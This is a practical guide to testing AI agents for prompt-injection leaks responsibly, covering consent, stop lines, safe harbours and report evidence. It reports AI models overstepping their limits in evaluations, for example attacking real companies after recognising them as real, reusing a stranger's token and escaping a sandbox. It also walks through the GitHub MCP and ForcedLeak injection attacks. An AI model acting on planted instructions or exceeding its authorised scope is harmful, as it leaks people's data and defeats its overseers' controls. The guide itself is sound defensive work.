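A published policy often gives consent in advance, as long as it covers both the product and the method. Testers should also follow the policy's instructions for identifying themselves. Anthropic, for example, requires bounty researchers to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to each request, which helps its staff recognise the traffic.

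Consent from the agent's maker doesn't cover the services the agent connects to. OpenAI pays for reports of MCP flaws but requires testers to follow the terms of service of any third party involved. So a researcher who tests ChatGPT with another company's document service also needs to check that company's rules. AppOmni (2023), which secures online business software, is stricter with its own researchers. They may test in an environment that the firm has acquired or that a customer or partner has agreed to provide, but they need the owner's explicit written authorisation before testing a third party's application.

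Where no policy applies, the tester has to ask. A security team can answer a request more quickly if it contains:

- the accounts or tenant that the tester will use, and the dates
- the product and setting under test, with one sentence on the suspected effect
- the address of the receiving server, what it records and when the tester will delete the records
- the likely number of requests
- a contact who can stop the test at once

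The reply should be in writing and name the product and the method. A general "thanks, go ahead" from a support desk probably won't help much if another department later objects. Salesforce has a procedure for scheduling security assessments and asks researchers to review its Security Assessment Agreement before they submit a report.

If the owner doesn't answer, the tester doesn't have consent, but can still report the stand-in result and ask the owner to run the last step. At least one company, Slack, invites this. It prohibits exfiltrating data, asks testers to do only the minimum needed to validate a flaw, and says it can check for itself whether data could have escaped and will set the reward accordingly. The prohibition might cover even a tester's own canary, so it's worth asking the company before sending one out of Slack.

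### What two published tests touched

Few published demonstrations stay entirely on the researchers' own machines, and two well-known ones from 2025 used live services in quite different ways.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the original account of the GitHub attack that Willison used as an example of the lethal trifecta. The researchers used the live GitHub service, the official GitHub MCP server, and Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus. Their demonstration account owned a public repository and several private ones. The user asked Claude to look at the public repository's issues, one of which contained a planted instruction. Claude then opened a public pull request containing the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

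The victim's account and repositories were set up for the demonstration, so the leak exposed no bystander's data. But the data was posted on a public page instead of a server the researchers owned, which was hard to avoid because the claim was that an attacker could collect it from GitHub itself. The planted issue was a larger risk, because anyone's agent could have read it and, in principle, followed it with that person's permissions. A tester who has to plant text in public should name the canary as the instruction's only target and remove the text as soon as the run ends.

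Invariant Labs argued that the flaw was in the design of the whole agent system, not in the code of GitHub's server. If so, a test on a stand-in server with the same tools would have shown most of the flaw without posting any text publicly. The live run added evidence that nothing on GitHub's side stopped the leak in May 2025, three months before GitHub announced its secret scanning. That scanning looks for credentials, so even now it might well miss a salary.

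The researchers published the full record of the agent's tool calls, which makes the sequence easy to check. They didn't publish a control, but that matters little here because an agent asked only to look at some issues has no ordinary reason to publish a salary. A control would matter more for a subtler leak. The researchers also apply the result to any agent that uses the server, whatever the model, but their experiments focused on Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs replied that many users choose "Always Allow", which is plausible.

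Noma Security's ForcedLeak is harder to judge. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents for handling customer records. According to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted in full as *ForcedLeak*, the researchers turned on Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves web form entries directly to the customer database. They planted an instruction in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with that entry, the agent collected the email addresses of other leads (potential customers) and put them into an image URL, so loading the image sent them out.

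Salesforce defended its pages against this with a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the user's browser may load images. But one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. They then set up a server on Amazon's Lightsail hosting service to receive the data. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) also describes the purchase and how the researchers showed that lead data reached their server's logs.

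| | Invented mail assistant | Invariant Labs | Noma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Released product on the tester's virtual machine | Claude Desktop | Agentforce, a live Salesforce service |
| Planted text | Message in the tester's own mail system | Issue on a public GitHub repository | Entry in a Salesforce web form |
| Private data | Canary document in a stand-in store | Demonstration account's private repositories | Email addresses of leads in Salesforce |
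| Where the data arrived | Tester's own server | Public pull request on GitHub | Rented Amazon server, under a domain that Salesforce still trusted |
| Main risk to other people | A gap in the network block | Their agents could read the planted issue | Their browsers or systems could contact the domain |

Noma switched on Web-to-Lead itself, so it presumably controlled the Salesforce organisation it tested. Its report doesn't specify which Salesforce edition Noma used or whether the leaked leads were invented. Both facts would have fitted in one line, and whether the test met Salesforce's rules depends on them.

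### Was buying the domain a safe test?

There are good reasons to defend the purchase. Noma regarded the expired domain as essential because the policy would have blocked an image from an unlisted address. A stand-in with a made-up policy would have missed the flaw. The domain was openly for sale, and while Noma held it, no criminal could buy it. Noma also says it found the flaw and reported it to Salesforce on the same day, 28 July 2025, so it doesn't seem to have kept the finding to itself for long.

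Web pages, apps and automatic processes may keep contacting a domain for months after it expires, and whoever buys the name receives whatever they send. Miramirkhani and colleagues measured this traffic in *Domains Do Change Their Spots* by buying 201 expired domains for $1,464.64. Between August and December 2019, their servers received about 650 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. One of the domains had belonged to a service that many universities used to track their computer labs.

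We can't infer from those figures how much traffic Noma received, because the researchers had looked for domains with heavy past use. In a smaller trial, domains with little past use attracted no more requests than servers with no domain. The Salesforce domain might have attracted just as few, but Noma couldn't have been sure of that before buying it, and a domain that Salesforce had listed as a trusted image source had probably been in use at some point.

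Passive logging doesn't remove the risk either. In January 2025, watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* described how the security firm bought more than 40 expired domains that hackers' tools still contacted. Its server only recorded each request and returned an error page, but the firm still learned the locations of over 4,000 compromised systems, and some requests contained passwords. Noma configured its server to log all incoming requests and keep the logs. It hasn't published whether it received anything other than its own test data.

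A safer test was possible because the user's browser enforces the content security policy, and in a test the tester controls the victim's browser. On that computer, the tester can point the expired domain to a local server and install a certificate so that the browser accepts the connection. The agent, the policy and the leak would all be real, but no one else's traffic could reach the server. Public registration records would show that an attacker could buy the domain. The tester would only have to infer that a buyer would receive the data, and it's hard to imagine a triager disputing that.

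Buying the domain to keep it away from criminals was reasonable, but running a public server on it that logged everything was an avoidable risk. A researcher who finds such a domain should tell its former owner at once. If someone else seems likely to buy it soon, the researcher can register it, leave it pointing at no server, and offer to transfer it the same day.

The eventual transfer matters because the danger returns if the new owner lets the domain lapse. All of So and colleagues' domains had expired again by the time they finished their analysis. To prevent this, watchTowr gave its domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation. In Noma's case, SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain after learning of the flaw. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that on 8 September 2025 Salesforce also began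 to enforce a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output.

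## When to stop testing, and what to do then

A careful test bench prevents most accidents, but some claims need a final run on a real service, where an agent can open a file or contact a host that the tester didn't expect. Testers therefore need stop lines, which are points at which they halt and report. They should set these before testing, because a tester whose attack is working can nearly always find a good reason to take one more step.

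Programme rules usually give a principle and leave the tester to decide exactly when to stop. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to reasonably prove that it exists. The tester has to work out which event in a log would go beyond that.

### Five stop lines

| Stop line | Rule behind it | Next step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
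| First sight of real data | Anthropic forbids using or keeping other people's data, and requires testers to report accidental access | Halt the agent, note the time and the kind of record, delete the contents, report the access | Turning a demonstration into a data breach |
| A credential that isn't the tester's | Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise anyone else's account | Leave it unused, keep no copy, report where it is | Logging in as a stranger to see whether the password works |
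| A write to a shared system | Anthropic forbids disrupting its systems or its customers' use of them | Halt, remove the text or file, record how long it was there, tell whoever runs the system | Giving strangers' agents an instruction or a program to run |
| Contact with a host that isn't on the test's list | OpenAI requires tests of MCP risks to follow third parties' terms of service | Cut the connection, delete anything the host returned, record the cause, report it to the host's owner if the request did more than load a public page | Attacking a company that never agreed to a test |
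| Enough proof | Anthropic's "minimally required" rule | Stop extending the attack and write the report | Collecting more access to make the report look impressive |

In the mail-assistant example, the victim's store held ten invented files. Suppose the tester repeats the attack on the real document service, and the tool log shows an eleventh file with a customer's name in it. The first step is to end the assistant's session, because it may already be opening another file. The tester doesn't need to know how the eleventh file got there before stopping.

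Deleting the data is hard because a good test bench records everything. The file's contents may be in the tool log, the screen recording, the receiving server and the agent's saved conversation. The model's developer probably has a copy too, since the application sends the model whatever the agent reads. The tester should delete each copy they can and mention any others in the report.

A short description, such as "one customer invoice, opened at 14:02 through the victim's account", can replace the contents. The company can usually use it to find the access in its own logs. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, which the bounty platform updated in July 2026, also ask researchers to leave third parties' personal data out of reports.

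A tester can find out whether a stranger's password or access token works only by using it, so the tester should stop as soon as the credential appears. The report can give its location and type, and the owner can check it and cancel it. This applies even to tokens that anyone can see. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent from one lab left a GitHub token where anyone could find it, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol used it. The institute counted that among the model's unsanctioned actions, according to OpenAI (2026).

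Testers can easily underestimate the effect of writing to a shared system. When Claude uploaded a malicious package to the PyPI registry during a misconfigured evaluation, one of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's malware scanner. The package sent back the scanner's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic notes that Claude hadn't known the company existed when it uploaded the package. Dependency hijacking means publishing a package under a name that someone else's software will install. Anthropic's bounty excludes it, so a tester who tried it on a public registry would take a large risk without earning a reward.

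Testing in public registries of agent skills carries a similar risk. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Testers might publish an instrumented skill, which reports back when an agent uses it. They can then learn whether people install skills without checking them, which they can't learn from a private copy of the registry. But everyone who installs the skill becomes a test subject without agreeing. Even a skill that only sends a short signal runs on their computers and reveals their network addresses.

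A researcher who only wants to show that a skill can take over an agent should install it privately on their own agent. If the claim is about the registry's checks, the researcher can ask the operator for a test listing that nobody else can install.

An attempt to reach an unlisted host matters much less if the firewall blocks it, because the tester then only has to find the cause and correct the setup. If the connection gets through, the tester should stop testing until they know exactly what the agent sent.

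The hardest stopping point to notice is having enough proof, because nothing has gone wrong. It helps to write down the claim and the observation that would prove it before the first run. In the example, the proof is that the reference number appears on the tester's server and no approval prompt appears on the screen. Once the tester has both, they shouldn't try another user's folder to see how far the attack reaches. They can still repeat the run with the same invented files, and often they have to, because a single success is weak evidence of how reliable an attack is.

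If a test has exposed someone's real data, a short message on the same day is better than a full report a week later. The message should state which product leaked the data, when, through which account, and whether the tester has stopped testing. It shouldn't make the details conditional on payment, because Anthropic's safe harbour covers only unconditional disclosures.

### A safe harbour covers one company

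The main legal reason for stopping at an unlisted host is that a safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. Suppose the mail assistant's maker has promised not to sue good-faith researchers, and a planted instruction makes the assistant open another customer's file at the document service. The maker can waive only its own claims over what happened, and the document service may have made no such promise.

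A tester who breaks the other company's terms can also lose the first company's protection. OpenAI requires MCP testers to comply with third parties' terms, so breaking those terms also breaks OpenAI's rules. Microsoft requires any penetration test against its systems to follow its Rules of Engagement.

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies on its platform can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The promise of support is probably the most useful for people who test agents, but it doesn't make them immune from third-party claims, and HackerOne's announcement doesn't explain what the support would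 involve. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls.

Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't widen a programme's scope either, according to HackerOne's documentation. HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor covers ordinary software such as websites and programming interfaces. New programmes get the older one by default, but companies have to choose the AI version separately. An agent leak can involve both kinds of research, because how the model responds to instructions is an AI behaviour and a missing access check is an ordinary flaw. A tester should look for both safe harbor badges on the programme's page before starting.

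Companies and platforms also disagree about who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne argues that a company shouldn't decide this alone, and shouldn't withdraw a safe harbour retroactively. If the company and the tester can't agree, HackerOne wants them to look to common practice among security researchers. Anthropic reserves the decision for itself, although it will generally presume good faith if a researcher keeps to its rules. Anyone planning a borderline step should therefore ask first, because a written answer will help much more than arguing the case later. Anthropic provides an email address for such questions.

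A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In May 2022 the Justice Department directed its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. According to *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Breaking a restriction in a website's terms of service isn't enough on its own for federal charges.

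The policy applies regardless of which company owns the computer, so it partly fills the gap that company safe harbours leave. But the department focuses on people who are allowed to use one part of a computer, such as one email account, and knowingly go into another part, such as other users' emails. This is close to what happens when an agent leaks other users' data to a tester. When a stranger's email first appears, the tester can truthfully say that the access was an accident. A tester who keeps reading can no longer say that and would have to rely on the good-faith exception. This is a strong reason to stop as soon as real data appears.

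Researchers shouldn't rely too heavily on the policy. Civil liability remains possible, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). Jenner & Block's client alert *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the department's comments give weight to technical barriers as well as contractual limits, so getting around a login will probably look worse than breaking a term of service.

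The policy is also only internal. SC Media reported that digital rights groups were concerned a future administration could interpret the law more harshly, and quoted Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who called the policy "no substitute for comprehensive CFAA reform". The department has since moved the 2022 announcement to its archive. Testers should check the current Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, before relying on the details. State laws and other countries' laws apply separately.

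HackerOne defines good-faith security research in the same words as the Justice Department. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the AI safe harbour is meant to build on the department's policy. But the safe harbour is only a promise from the companies that adopt it. A tester who has already entered another company's system should talk to a lawyer before writing to the company, ideally that same day.

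### The Cathedral dispute

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge afterwards whether a tester stopped in time. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bounty programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had reviewed. According to the draft, the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into internal systems through flaws in third-party business software, and they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages.

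Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems and accessed data including business contacts and some basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. A spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

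Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security, and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Cathedral had reported through the programme earlier in October and notified the software's vendors, whose names it withheld for security reasons. Anthropic told federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed their fixes.

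Both companies had an interest in how serious the finding looked. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses, while Anthropic has to reassure its customers. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His view is good evidence that the finding mattered, but it doesn't show whether Cathedral went too far.

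On a strict reading of Anthropic's rules, Cathedral should have stopped at the first real transcript or salary record. It could then have told Anthropic that other tools might be exposed in the same way. Cathedral could answer that flaws in several vendors' products are separate vulnerabilities, each needing its own proof. That defence would be fair if the agents opened one record in each system, but poor if they searched Slack for discussions of advanced models. The news reports don't include the logs that would show which they did.

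Even if Anthropic's permission covered the whole test, it couldn't cover the vendors of the third-party software. If a vendor runs the software on its own servers, breaking into Anthropic's account there also means breaking into the vendor's service. Cathedral notified the vendors only after its agents had used the flaws. It would have been safer to stop at the first flaw in a vendor's product and ask both Anthropic and the vendor before exploiting it.

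Future testers can avoid one part of the dispute by including with their first report a complete list of the requests their tools made, including the failed ones, with any real data removed. The company would then have little reason to complain that the tester hid something.

### When the tester is itself an agent

Cathedral used agents to do the testing, which makes rules about when to stop harder to enforce. An agent may process a stranger's name in a log and continue testing, whereas a person who sees it can decide to stop.

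The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during misconfigured tests, show how differently models can behave when there are signs that a target is real. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before recognising that the target was real and stopping. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison of the models.

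Anthropic had incorrectly told these models that they had no internet access, and it hadn't limited where they could look for the secret they were supposed to find, so they weren't exactly disobeying an order. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute's July test gives some reason to doubt that. Its prompt identified the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The institute had left the internet connected so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It still found 19 events outside the intended limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. Besides reusing the token, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet.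 OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted that server.

This is enough to show that a tester shouldn't rely on the prompt to limit an agent. The network has to enforce the limit, so that it works whatever the model concludes about its situation. But even this isn't clear evidence that models ignore a direct ban, because the institute hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

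Anthropic came to much the same view. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Run the agent in a hardened, isolated environment that by default can reach only the model's own programming interface, and verify this before every evaluation.
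- Let the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, with an instruction to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.
- State the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
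- Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the agent leaves the scope.

The advice about wording addresses a weakness in the July tests. A false claim gives the model a reason to treat any real system it reaches as part of the exercise, whereas an instruction still applies if the network block fails.

Blocks can fail, so testers need fast monitoring as well as a firewall. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test, and had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK institute's evaluation began on 25 July, and its staff identified the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only when it reviewed old runs in July. Its newer monitor blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends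 the task and alerts a person.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into more strongly isolated environments. Both sets of evaluations were running again by the end of August.

Most bounty researchers use public models with their normal safeguards, so their agents are less likely to do this kind of damage. But they can turn the same five stop lines into controls on their own machines fairly cheaply:

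1. The firewall allows only the listed hosts, and any attempt to reach another one ends the run.
2. The agent gets only credentials that the tester created for the run, and they expire the same day.
3. A filter checks each tool result before the model receives it, and pauses the run if it finds a credential or a record without the canary mark.
4. The agent can't post, publish or upload anything outside the test bench unless a person approves it.
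5. The run ends automatically when the canary arrives at the receiving server.

The last control is especially useful because an agent with an open-ended goal may keep going after a successful leak. The filter will miss some real data and sometimes stop a harmless run, so the tester still has to read the logs.

Controls like these are becoming part of ordinary security advice. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that the problem is increasingly about what authority an AI has, which actions need approval and how to keep it within scope. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the automated-testing project pwnkit, calls an update from HackerOne the first major response by a bounty platform. pwnkit argues that a testing agent now has to follow a written conduct policy as well as find bugs, and must not spoil a programme for the next researcher. None of the published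 papers on testing agents that pwnkit had read dealt with either requirement.

Researchers should assume they will have to answer for whatever their agents do. If an agent's reasoning states that a target is real and nobody reads that reasoning, the log will contain a clear warning that the researcher missed, and it would be difficult to present the testing as careful.

### Do strict limits hide the real damage?

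Strict rules on when to stop testing can make a serious flaw look minor. A researcher who finds a token but doesn't use it can't show that it opens the payroll system. Some programmes even reward researchers for going further. Anthropic, for example, treats flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated jobs attached to a code repository, as non-core unless the researcher can show that they affect a core asset. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues that trust in AI systems erodes quickly if nobody tests them under "real-world conditions". Cathedral's report would probably have attracted far less attention in Washington if it had described only a flaw in a sales tool.

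After a researcher stops testing, the company can find out the rest more safely. Its staff can look up what a token gives access to or which files an account can read, without an outsider seeing the contents. Anthropic promises to validate the vulnerabilities that researchers report. Slack goes further because it offers to check the effect of a leak itself, and the reward depends on the result.

That is a good answer if the triager is willing to look. But a company that would prefer a low rating has little reason to search for worse effects, and the researcher can't check what it found. Researchers can make the internal check harder to skip by asking a specific question, such as "Can the account in line 40 of this log read the payroll folder?", instead of giving a general warning that the flaw "could lead to full compromise".

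Researchers can also propose a test that exposes nobody's data. The company puts a marked, invented file in the system the researcher believes is reachable and gives written permission for one attempt to fetch it. If the attempt succeeds, it proves the full reach of the attack. This takes the company some work, so it makes most sense when the result would change the severity rating. If another firm runs the system, that firm has to agree as well.

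If the company refuses both requests, the researcher still shouldn't take the extra step alone. Taking it might raise the payment, but the researcher could lose the safe harbour.

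## What evidence a triager needs, and how to show that an attack repeats

The triager didn't see the test and doesn't know the researcher, and many of the other reports in the queue describe flaws that don't exist. A good report therefore lets the triager reproduce the leak, or at least check from the records that it happened. Because planted instructions don't work every time, the report also has to show how often the attack succeeds.

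### What the report should contain

Anthropic's bug bounty requires a working proof of concept and pays nothing for a report that isn't detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. Being first counts only if Anthropic can fully reproduce the report, so a researcher who rushes out a thin report may lose the reward to someone who submits a more complete one later. HackerOne asks for either clear steps or a working proof of concept. For an agent leak it's better to send both, because the steps will sometimes fail by chance, and the record of a successful run gives the triager a reason to try again.

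For the mail assistant on the test bench, a sound report would contain the following, with invented results:

| Item | In the mail-assistant report | Why the triager needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | The assistant's build number and the model name in its settings | Another version may behave differently |
| Date and time | Start and end of every run, with the time zone | To find the runs in the company's own logs |
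| Settings and permissions | Approval for outside sending switched on; connector can read all ten files | To see which of the maker's promises applied |
| Exact starting state | New session, empty memory, the invented files, the inbox, the planted message | To rebuild the test |
| Full tool-call log | Each call with its input, its result and any approval request | To see which step leaked the data, and that the assistant took it |
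| Arrival of the canary | The receiving server's record of the reference number, matched to the tool log by time | To confirm that the data got out |
| Runs attempted and succeeded | 14 leaks in 20 runs, with all 20 logs | To know how many times to try |
| Control result | No leaks in 20 runs without the planted instruction | To confirm that the instruction caused the leak |
| Proposed fix | Ask for approval before the web tool contacts a new address | To find the right engineers and check their fix |

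Most of this evidence belongs in attachments. The report's first paragraph needs to state only which promise the product broke, the setting, and how many of the attempts succeeded. The planted message should be attached as a file, exactly as the assistant received it, because a retyped copy may lose formatting that the model reads.

The best evidence on which details matter comes from ordinary software. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports, most of them not about security, from 101 open-source projects. Among reports that maintainers had confirmed or rejected, the odds of confirmation (the chance of confirmation divided by the chance of rejection) were a third lower if the report didn't name the faulty component. They were about a fifth lower if it left out the trigger, the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour or the steps to reproduce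 the bug. Leaving out details of the environment, such as the version, made no measurable difference.

That last result probably doesn't carry over to agents, though it seems to count against the first row of the table. An ordinary bug often survives through many versions, and a maintainer can install any of them, but the triager of a hosted agent may be unable to restore last week's model. The other results are only associations, since careful reporters may both fill in more fields and find more real bugs, but naming the component takes only one line.

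HackerOne's rule against third parties' personal data in reports is easy to follow if the tester uses only invented data. Real data is most likely to slip in through the attachments. A full tool-call log can include a working access token or a colleague's address, and a screen recording can capture a notification from the tester's real mailbox. Under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if nobody objects, so a leftover token could reach far more people than the triager. The tester should replace such details with a visible mark so that nobody mistakes the redaction for tampering.

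The proposed fix should be short and separate from the observations. It can affect the payment, since OpenAI's safety programme reserves its highest rewards for consistently reproducible, serious flaws reported with clear recommendations, according to SecurityWeek. But outsiders often guess wrong about fixes. Liu and colleagues examined proposed fixes in reports of confirmed bugs and found that maintainers had rejected about a third of the fixes. If the fix is in its own paragraph, a triager can reject it without doubting the leak.

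### Machine-written reports

Triagers can no longer treat a well-written report as a sign of careful work. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes AI-generated bounty reports that look convincing at first but contain fabricated evidence. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), the hard part of triage has shifted from spotting obviously bad reports to working out whether a well-structured one describes a real flaw.

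The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), about 15% of its security reports had been valid over the long term, but only 5% were valid in 2025, when the number of reports reached a record. Computer Weekly reported that in January 2026 the project received seven reports in 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had tried submission forms, tools to detect AI-written text and reputation checks without much success. They stopped paying for reports at the start of February.

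Larger programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or low-quality AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, temporarily stopped accepting new ones.

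In March, Google's open-source bug bounty programme began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, the company's automated testing service (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). On 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because it was receiving more and more automated submissions, and the vast majority were invalid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, researchers have to try its other programmes.

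In May, GitHub told researchers to put effort into a working proof of concept and said that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. Its queue of reports was still growing in July, when it announced a restructuring (GitHub, 2026). It now has a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Meanwhile, the reports that curl received got much better. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, even though almost every report now involved AI and reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May curl was getting more than one report a day and he was working longer hours than ever.

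It's hard to tell how much of this recovery came from ending the payments, because AI tools were improving at the same time. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better tools probably explain a lot of it. But in October Google was still paying for reports and was still overwhelmed by invalid ones, so payments probably attract bad reports even when the tools are good.

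Researchers can use AI as long as they check its output before submitting it. Anthropic can close AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical, and it requires researchers to validate every flaw themselves. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has validated the finding, according to a summary by daily.dev.

The study of open-source reports supports that distinction. The odds of confirmation were more than twice as high when reporters had used AI to reproduce a bug, but about the same when they had used it to write the report. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproduction scripts or steps that AI had clearly generated (24%), compared with 5% of the others. The AI sample is small, but running a script before sending it takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

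Reports of bugs that AI had found by itself often got no answer. Projects closed 160 of them within 90 days, 96 of those without a clear verdict. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that there was no person to answer questions. They advise reporters to disclose what AI contributed, mark untested claims as hypotheses, and put the observed failure before any AI diagnosis.

The researchers also followed their own advice in 53 reports. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and hadn't decided on the other 14, so they confirmed 95% of the reports they decided on. The researchers had found all of these bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and maintainers generally confirm about 73% of the fuzzing reports they decide on. So the advice may have helped, but by much less than a comparison with all bug reports would suggest.

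OpenAI has responded to the same pressures by paying more for good evidence. Since November, its security programme has multiplied the base reward for high-quality reports (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The maximum base reward is still $100,000, but bonuses can raise the payout to $172,000. OpenAI's reason is that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and understand its impact.

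### What OpenAI's 50% rule leaves open

OpenAI's safety programme requires that, if a stranger's text hijacks a victim's agent, the behaviour must be reproducible "at least 50% of the time". The programme's announcement sets no rate for other harmful actions by agents, though it does require plausible and material harm. With a stated rate, researchers know what to aim for and have grounds to object if a triager closes a report after one failed attempt.

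But OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how to count, and several choices can change the result:

- The number of runs. One success in two attempts is 50%, and so is 50 in 100.
- Fresh sessions. If all the runs take place in one conversation, the model can still read its earlier answers and may repeat them. Ten such runs can be closer to one observation than to ten.
- The model version. An attack may work 70% of the time on the day of the report and 30% of the time when the triager gets to it.
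- What counts as success. The assistant might open the price list as instructed but stop at an approval prompt, so that the hijack works and the leak doesn't.
- Whose runs count. The researcher's tally and the triager's may differ by chance alone.

Until OpenAI settles these points, researchers can choose sensible definitions and state them. For the mail assistant, each run should begin in a new session with an empty memory, a restored inbox and a new reference number. A run succeeds if the number reaches the tester's server and no approval prompt appears. Any other outcome counts as a failure, including crashes and partial leaks, though the report can describe these separately.

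### How many runs are enough

If each run has the same chance of success, p, and the runs don't affect one another, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the attack on the mail assistant works half the time. It would succeed in all five of five runs only 3.1% of the time, so five successes in five runs are fairly good evidence that the true rate is above half. Seven successes in ten runs are much weaker evidence, because an attack with a 50% success rate would succeed at least seven times in ten runs 17% of the time.

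Chance can also hide a valid finding. An attack that truly works 60% of the time meets OpenAI's rule, but in about one test in six it will succeed in fewer than half of ten runs. The table gives the chance that an attack will succeed in at least half of the runs:

| True success rate | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 87% |
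| 80% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |

Ten runs are usually enough for an attack that works most of the time. If the success rate is near the threshold, the result still depends heavily on chance, even with 20 runs.

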